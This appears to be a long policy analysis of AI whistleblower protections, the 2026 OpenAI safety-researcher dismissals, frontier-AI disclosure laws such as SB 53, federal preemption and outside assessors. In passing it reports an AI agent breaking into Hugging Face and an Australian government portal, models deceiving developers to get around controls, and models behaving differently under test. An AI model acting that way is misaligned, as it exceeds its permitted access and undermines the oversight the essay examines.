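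If a company retaliates, the state can fine it at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes, and OpenAI, with more than $40 billion, in about eight seconds. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, may not be able to sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as protected, but the statute mentions only employees.

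### The federal bill and the European channel

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would cover contractors and former employees, and it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as well as those who report violations of federal law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November. A separate House draft from June would protect whistleblowers but also preempt state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. A group that wants only the protections may have to decide whether to accept the preemption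 too.

European Union law gives more protection to people who go public. The 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer for what a worker reports. It protects workers who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. Since November 2025 people have been able to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office, and the directive has covered such reports since August 2026. The report must still concern a breach, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a serious risk can itself be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but European law probably wouldn't protect her if her employer then dismissed her.

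### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. If he refused, he could lose nearly two million dollars' worth of shares he had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed, so new recruits couldn't learn about it from them.

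Kokotajlo refused, and said publicly he had given up the shares so he could criticise the company. Because the terms were secret, departing employees couldn't find out whether others objected too. In May the news site Vox published the terms. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Within about a week of the terms becoming public, OpenAI promised not to take back shares people had earned and released most former employees from the ban on criticism, although no court had ordered it to.

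This dispute led to a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and tolerate open criticism that revealed no trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after every other route had failed.

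SB 53 has since required the largest developers to provide part of the anonymous route. It also forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report. It doesn't clearly forbid a company from paying people not to criticise it in a newspaper, and it doesn't give anyone the right to go public as a last resort.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

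Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of misconduct. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak.

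Investigators asked the three and others to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR examine the logs of the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
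|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and he took out company secrets before sharing it |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to end her access, and she reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

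OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. This last claim does not fit well with what Wang says she was told, unless the company objected to how she used the access.

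The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The deleted messages make it harder for either side to prove its case. Wiblin thinks the differing reasons were probably a pretext, but the three could have broken different rules, and a company may well act against everyone involved in an investigation on the day it ends. A company can also worry about leaks without wanting to punish critics. Even Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to METR, tells them not to share the designs of its models.

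SB 53 would probably not protect anything the researchers said to Greenblatt, because he is not an official. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak also said he spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and that he believes these warnings led to his firing. The law can protect warnings to managers, but Korbak would have to show that he reported a danger as grave as the statute requires and that the report contributed to his dismissal.

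The researchers feared OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI announced that it had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research work inside the company on a trial basis. METR said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The effect on other staff is harder to judge. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, but he has a stake in the dispute and they have not spoken publicly. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A citizens' group can ask any developer whether it has such rules and will publish them.

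### From Project Maven to "Pacing the Frontier"

A company can dismiss three people more easily than a thousand, and a public count of signatures shows hesitant employees how many colleagues have already joined. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes the influence of AI workers partly to a shared culture and partly to the shortage of people with their skills.

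The victory was limited, because the Pentagon found other contractors and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Google and Amazon also kept a cloud contract with Israel that some of their workers opposed, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests in its offices.

A protest at one company does little if a rival will take the work. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI tried to prevent this with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the two companies were then said to be negotiating over the terms Anthropic had rejected. The signatories urged both companies to resist pressure to loosen their limits.

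"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, went further by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It warned that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

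On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) gave the number of signers as 1,324 a few days later. Some of the anonymous signers may have feared their employers, though others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

It is debatable whether the letter was a protest. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer as signatories. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim as a company. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees can make a company do something its leaders oppose. A sceptic could add that it required nothing of the companies, since it asked the government to act. The signatories' answer, given in the letter, is that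 the tools for slowing down together don't yet exist.

Public support for pacing AI development grew quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the world might need to pace development so that society has time to adapt. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning about human extinction, after which Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing. The legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws also called on the companies to slow down together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

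The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had admitted a week before the letter appeared. Coxon said that METR's report on the break-in had shaken him. The letter's clearest contribution may have been to give the idea a shared name, "pacing", a term the dismissed researchers say Wang coined. Executives' endorsements still fall far short of the tools the signatories asked for.

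### Whose interests employees serve

Employees who own shares can lose money when a protest damages their company. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a scandal cut the company's value by 10%. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were apparently among the few who didn't sign. Many who signed may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but staff pressure like this can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it.

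AI agents may also make the threat to resign less effective. At OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays to each human one, people supply about 15% of the total. If a tenth of the researchers left and the agents carried on as before, the company would lose only about 1.5% of its research workdays. The actual harm to its research would be greater, because agents still need people to direct and check their work, and a few of those people may become harder to replace. But if agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to see and report what happens in it.

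The employees with the most influence aren't typical of AI workers or of the public. Reis's definition of AI workers covers researchers and engineers but leaves out people who label data and moderate content. These workers may see a product's harms early, but they are much easier to replace, and many are contractors, whom SB 53 doesn't protect. Well-paid engineers may also want different things from the rest of the public. Some voters would have been glad for Google to help the Pentagon, and some patients would object to any delay in medical AI. A statement by a thousand engineers that their company can't monitor its models is valuable evidence about the models, but it doesn't settle how much risk everyone else should accept.

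## Writing disclosure duties into law

An engineer at an AI company can report only what she sees, and she may lose her job for it. A disclosure duty requires the company itself to hand over information on a fixed schedule. Its drafters must decide who has to disclose what, to whom and how soon, what they may withhold, and what the penalty is for a breach.

California's SB 53 is worth studying because other states have built on it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 instead follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design and describe their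 own safeguards, and officials receive some information to help them check those descriptions.

### Who has to disclose

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has two tests. The first is the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and applies as soon as training begins. A first run of 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. Under the second test, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

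Alder and Birch are invented companies that have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder had revenue of $400 million last year, and Birch had $20 billion.

| Under SB 53 | Alder | Birch | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | no | yes | the public |
| Basic transparency report: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | yes | yes | the public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | no | yes | the public |
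| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | no | yes | officials only |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | yes | yes | officials only |
| Fine for a breach | none | up to $1 million per violation | |

Alder must report an incident, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

Revenue is easy to look up in a company's accounts, and the test spares firms that can't afford a compliance department. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors can spend $3 billion on a model before it sells anything. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so if Alder's revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until 2028. Some AI companies have grown almost that fast. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress,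 combines a lower revenue test of $50 million with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over three years. Alder would probably count as large under that test, but outsiders would find spending harder to check than revenue.

The computing threshold has a different weakness, because it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and SB 53 would no longer cover it. The legislature anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The FRONTIER Act would let an official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds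 but not lower them. That protects smaller firms from a regulator who keeps expanding the law's coverage, but it leaves no quick way to respond if dangerous models can be trained with less computing.

### What the company has to write down

Birch must describe in its framework how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally gets around its monitors. Birch must also follow the framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke such a promise risked embarrassment, but now the state's attorney general can sue it.

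The law's weak point is that Birch chooses its own promises. It could promise to test whether every model helps people make biological weapons, and not to release one that raises a novice's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Or it could promise to consider biological risks and respond as appropriate. Only the first promise is easy to break, so the threat of a fine gives Birch's lawyers a reason to prefer the second. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

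A drafter can deal with this by setting minimum contents for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for them. The objection is that companies know more about testing than officials do, and that a test written into a regulation may be obsolete in a year. A drafter could also let the company choose the test but require it to state, for each threshold, what it measures, when, and who decides what happens next.

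Birch can also drop a promise from its framework before telling the public, because SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a significant change and the reasons for it. A citizens' group that saves a copy of each version can compare them.

SB 53 deals with internal deployment separately from the transparency report, which is due by the time a model is released. Birch must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public doesn't see them. Incident reports and employees' reports under SB 53's whistleblower clauses are also exempt. The exemption covers the reports themselves, so a group could still ask how many companies have filed one, though the office might refuse to answer.

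Companies probably write more frankly for an official than for their competitors and critics. But the office has no power under SB 53 to stop a model, so it can do little about an alarming summary except pass on a warning.

### What counts as an incident, and how soon it must be reported

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in immediate danger. The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days, which is what legislators tend to argue about. Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

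The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known incident since SB 53 took effect, but it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it. The law probably didn't, because the break-in apparently injured nobody. However, a lawyer could argue that the clause on deception applied, since the test was designed to measure hacking and not whether the models would deceive OpenAI.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written in response to the break-in, has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

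The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury, so companies would have to report any loss of control. But it doesn't define the term, so a cautious company might report every agent that opened the wrong file. Given how many transcripts Anthropic's monitors flag each week, a broad definition could easily produce more reports than an office can read. A drafter might avoid both problems by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer system outside the company, even if it does no damage.

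The bill would also start the reporting period earlier. A company would have 72 hours from when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it couldn't wait for its lawyers to finish classifying the event. OpenAI discovered in August that its agent had broken into the Australian government portal, so under this rule its report would have been due by 3 September at the latest, a week before it told the Australians. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to tell the organisation that its model broke into.

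Members of the public can also report incidents in California. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's.

### What a company may black out

SB 53 lets a developer remove anything from a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to approve the cuts, and no official automatically receives the full text. A citizens' group can still ask an assessor who has seen the full text whether the developer's description is accurate.

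Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would get the unredacted copy. But the bill also adds a reason for redaction, protecting a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Most of a framework describes such mechanisms, so a company could use this reason to redact much of it.

SB 53 lets companies withhold some information, but it forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The only exception is for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The rule isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to what a chief executive says in an interview. The federal bill's rule is narrower, covering only statements in transparency reports that the company knows are inaccurate or misleading.

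### What a breach costs

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours, and Birch takes it in every 26 minutes. For a person who earns $50,000 a year, the equivalent fines would be $100 and $2.50.

The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum fine but counts each day as a separate violation. The European Union's AI Act sets the maximum for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

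| Maximum fine | Revenue just over $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million (6%) | $30 million (0.15%) |
| EU AI Act | about 3% or slightly more | $600 million (3%) |

Suppose publishing an awkward test result would delay a release and cost Birch $7.7 million, or 2% of one week's revenue. Paying California's fine would then be cheaper, even if Birch were certain to get caught. This calculation leaves out that a lawsuit by the state can force a company to hand over its emails and may frighten investors, and that skipping one test could break several duties at once. Still, a fixed fine deters a company less as it grows, and the largest companies usually have the most capable models.

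Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A citizens' group that spots a breach can't sue under the law, but it can write to the attorney general, quoting the promise from the company's framework next to the evidence that the company broke it.

### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York and Illinois have followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's rules are older and broader, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with them.

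| | In force | Reaches the public | Goes to officials | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | frameworks and transparency reports | incidents and summaries of risk from internal use, both confidential | no |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | frameworks and transparency reports | incidents, and a statement of who owns the company | no |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | frameworks | disclosures to the state | yes, every year |
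| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | a summary of the training data, and shortened safety documents where needed | full frameworks, reports on each model, and incidents | no, though the code expects outside evaluation in most cases |

New York's incident deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines. New York's main advantage is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will each pay a share of the cost of administering the ownership statements, so that work won't depend entirely on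 the state budget. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that, as in California, the public can report incidents but can't sue.

In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Such an audit can catch a company that skips a promised test, but it can't do much about a framework that promises very little.

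The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and needs extra safeguards. California's threshold is ten times higher. The EU also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, with some allowance for trade secrets. California's SB 53 has no such rule, though an older state law requires some documentation of training data. Under the EU's code of practice, companies must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure to officials within 2 days, and have up to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act. European officials see far more of this information than the public does. People elsewhere can also use what companies publish for Europe. A parents' group in Ohio, for example, can read the training data summaries.

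CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The consensus is fairly limited, because the laws requiring them specify much more about what a framework must discuss than about how safe a model has to be.

### California's first year

There is still little public evidence on how well companies comply with SB 53. The state's first annual reports on incidents and employees' warnings are due from 1 January 2027, with the information anonymised and combined. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials may leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which one had an incident.

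*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discusses how to put SB 53 into practice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published the report in November. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait. The report leaves several basic choices to the state, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should look at first. It also recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

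One co-author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser to the project now works for OpenAI. These jobs don't make their advice wrong, and few people know the subject as well as they do. But readers who want to know whether SB 53 is working should also hear from people with less of a stake in it.

An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods.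 It said there was no evidence that the model could. The group was able to make its case from published documents alone, as the law intended. But because OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence, it could offer a reading under which it had done nothing wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, without any systematic check, enforcement would depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This fits what happened in 2026, when the public learned about that summer's incidents from victims, reporters, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements. Any reports that California's officials also received are confidential by law.

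### Whether Congress should override the states

Congress could pass a national law that replaces all these state laws and stops states from making their own rules on the same matter. This is called preemption, and the AI industry and the White House have wanted it for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress the following March for a national standard that would override state laws that "impose undue burdens". An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, as the privacy group EPIC points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or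 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration has also pressured individual states. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed HB 286, which used the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing power and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to a state office within 15 days and, if their chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors, publish a plan to protect children. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House didn't end his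 career, though primaries depend on many things besides AI.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first serious compromise, a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected that the industry would use the preemption clause to get all sorts of protections struck down in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework yet, but harmful on balance because of the preemption.

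In July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general consumer and privacy laws, and regulate how people use AI. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether laws already in force would survive, but the sponsors meant to replace them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

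Under the bill, Californians would gain annual audits, daily fines and a broader definition of an incident. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and could sue for the fines unless the federal attorney general already had a case pending over the same violation. But California would lose its broader ban on misleading statements and could not add a duty of its own if the federal rules proved too weak.

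Trahan has since changed her mind about that last point. On 19 November she published an outline under which the bill would set a federal minimum and override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

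A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal laws differ only in a number. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, it would override a state deadline of 15 days but not one of 24 hours. The floor is harder to apply if a state sets a 24-hour deadline but defines far fewer events as incidents. Someone would have to decide whether the state law was more protective overall, and companies would probably ask the courts to do so.

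Supporters of a single standard argue that AI models are sold in every state, so fifty sets of rules would multiply paperwork without making anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make this case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The federal government can also draw on intelligence agencies and negotiate with other countries, which a state such as Utah can't. State laws also face a democratic objection that their supporters seldom have to answer. If every developer follows California's rules, people in Texas live under a law that none of their representatives voted on.

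The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, and it covers state AI laws in general. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few of them were about frontier models.

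The patchwork is much smaller for frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard already (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. The remaining burden is overlapping definitions and separate forms, which are a nuisance for a company the size of Birch but little reason to stop building models.

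The strongest argument for state laws is that states have passed them, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's law gave Illinois a text to improve on within a year. A state can also fix a mistake in its own law and let others see the result, whereas if a national ceiling sets the computing threshold too high, everyone has to wait for Congress or a federal agency to change it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said that the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Small groups of citizens have a practical reason to agree with her, because under a ceiling the industry needs to win only once, in Washington, where it has the most lobbyists.

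A floor keeps most of this flexibility while protecting people in states that pass nothing, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would require support from both parties. That is still true after the November elections. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Lieu, who joins their House leadership, says he would reject a ceiling. But a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

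### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents of these laws think the largest AI companies want them for selfish reasons. In October 2025 David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when a law or an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. An established company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its smaller rivals more.

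The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes 1% of revenue from a developer earning just over $500 million and 0.025% from Birch, so the smaller company spends 40 times as large a share. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, which his company had supported, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

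Amodei's answer works for most start-ups, which don't train frontier models and so have no duties under SB 53. It works less well for a company like Alder, which could become a serious rival and will cross the threshold if it succeeds. A drafter could reduce this burden by phasing the duties in over a couple of years, but the public would then know less about a company while it was growing fastest.

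Critics of the industry tend to make another version of the charge, that large companies support weak laws to head off stronger ones. This view has some support. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so the law required them to change fairly little. Legislators should remove duties if Sacks is right and add some if the industry's critics are right.

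Legislators can ask each company that supports a bill what it would have to do differently if the bill passed. If the answer is nothing, the bill only puts existing practice into law. That may still be worth doing, because companies can cut back on voluntary disclosure, as several did in 2025.

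## Having outsiders check what the companies say

A law can make a company publish a safety plan, but somebody has to check whether the company follows it. Employees may know, but they can lose their jobs for saying so. California's officials mainly see what companies send them. An independent assessor can read records that the public never sees and report whether they support the company's claims. The value of that report depends on the assessor's skill and the terms the assessor worked under.

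### What an assessor can find out

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In the first, assessors run their own tests, as several organisations did on GPT-5 before its release. In the second, assessors review the company's tests, as they did for the open-weight model gpt-oss, because few outsiders had the computing power to repeat those tests. OpenAI changed its method after some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. In the third, subject experts try a model on problems from their own field. In one exercise, specialists judged how much a model's advice would help a novice with biological work.

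The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "confirmation" to mean an outside check of a developer's own assessment. Such a check can reveal that a company misreported a result, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that the company's test wasn't designed to find.

Until recently, outsiders could often test only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo would get some of that work, but its argument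 fits the events of summer 2026, when internal models caused some of the worst incidents.

### How to tell whether an assessor is independent

A citizens' group can start by asking who chose the assessor. Usually the company did, and it may prefer people it has found easy to work with. Assessors know this and may soften a report to get invited back.

The group should then ask who paid the assessor. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a good result, but assessors may still hope for another contract. Even an assessor who takes no money needs access, which only the company can give.

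How much outsiders can check depends partly on how long they have. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The group can ask how many people worked on an investigation, for how many days, and whether they could follow a lead outside the agreed subject. It should also ask whom they could question, because an engineer may know that colleagues distrust a test even if nobody has written it down.

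A company that chooses which reports to publish can still mislead the public, even when all these questions have good answers. Suppose a model is dangerous, and a competent assessor would still pass it by mistake 20% of the time. If the company hires one assessor and has to publish the result, the public has a 20% chance of reading that the model is safe. If it hires five equally competent assessors and publishes only the favorable reports, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The figure would be lower if the assessors tended to make the same mistakes, but it could not fall below 20%.

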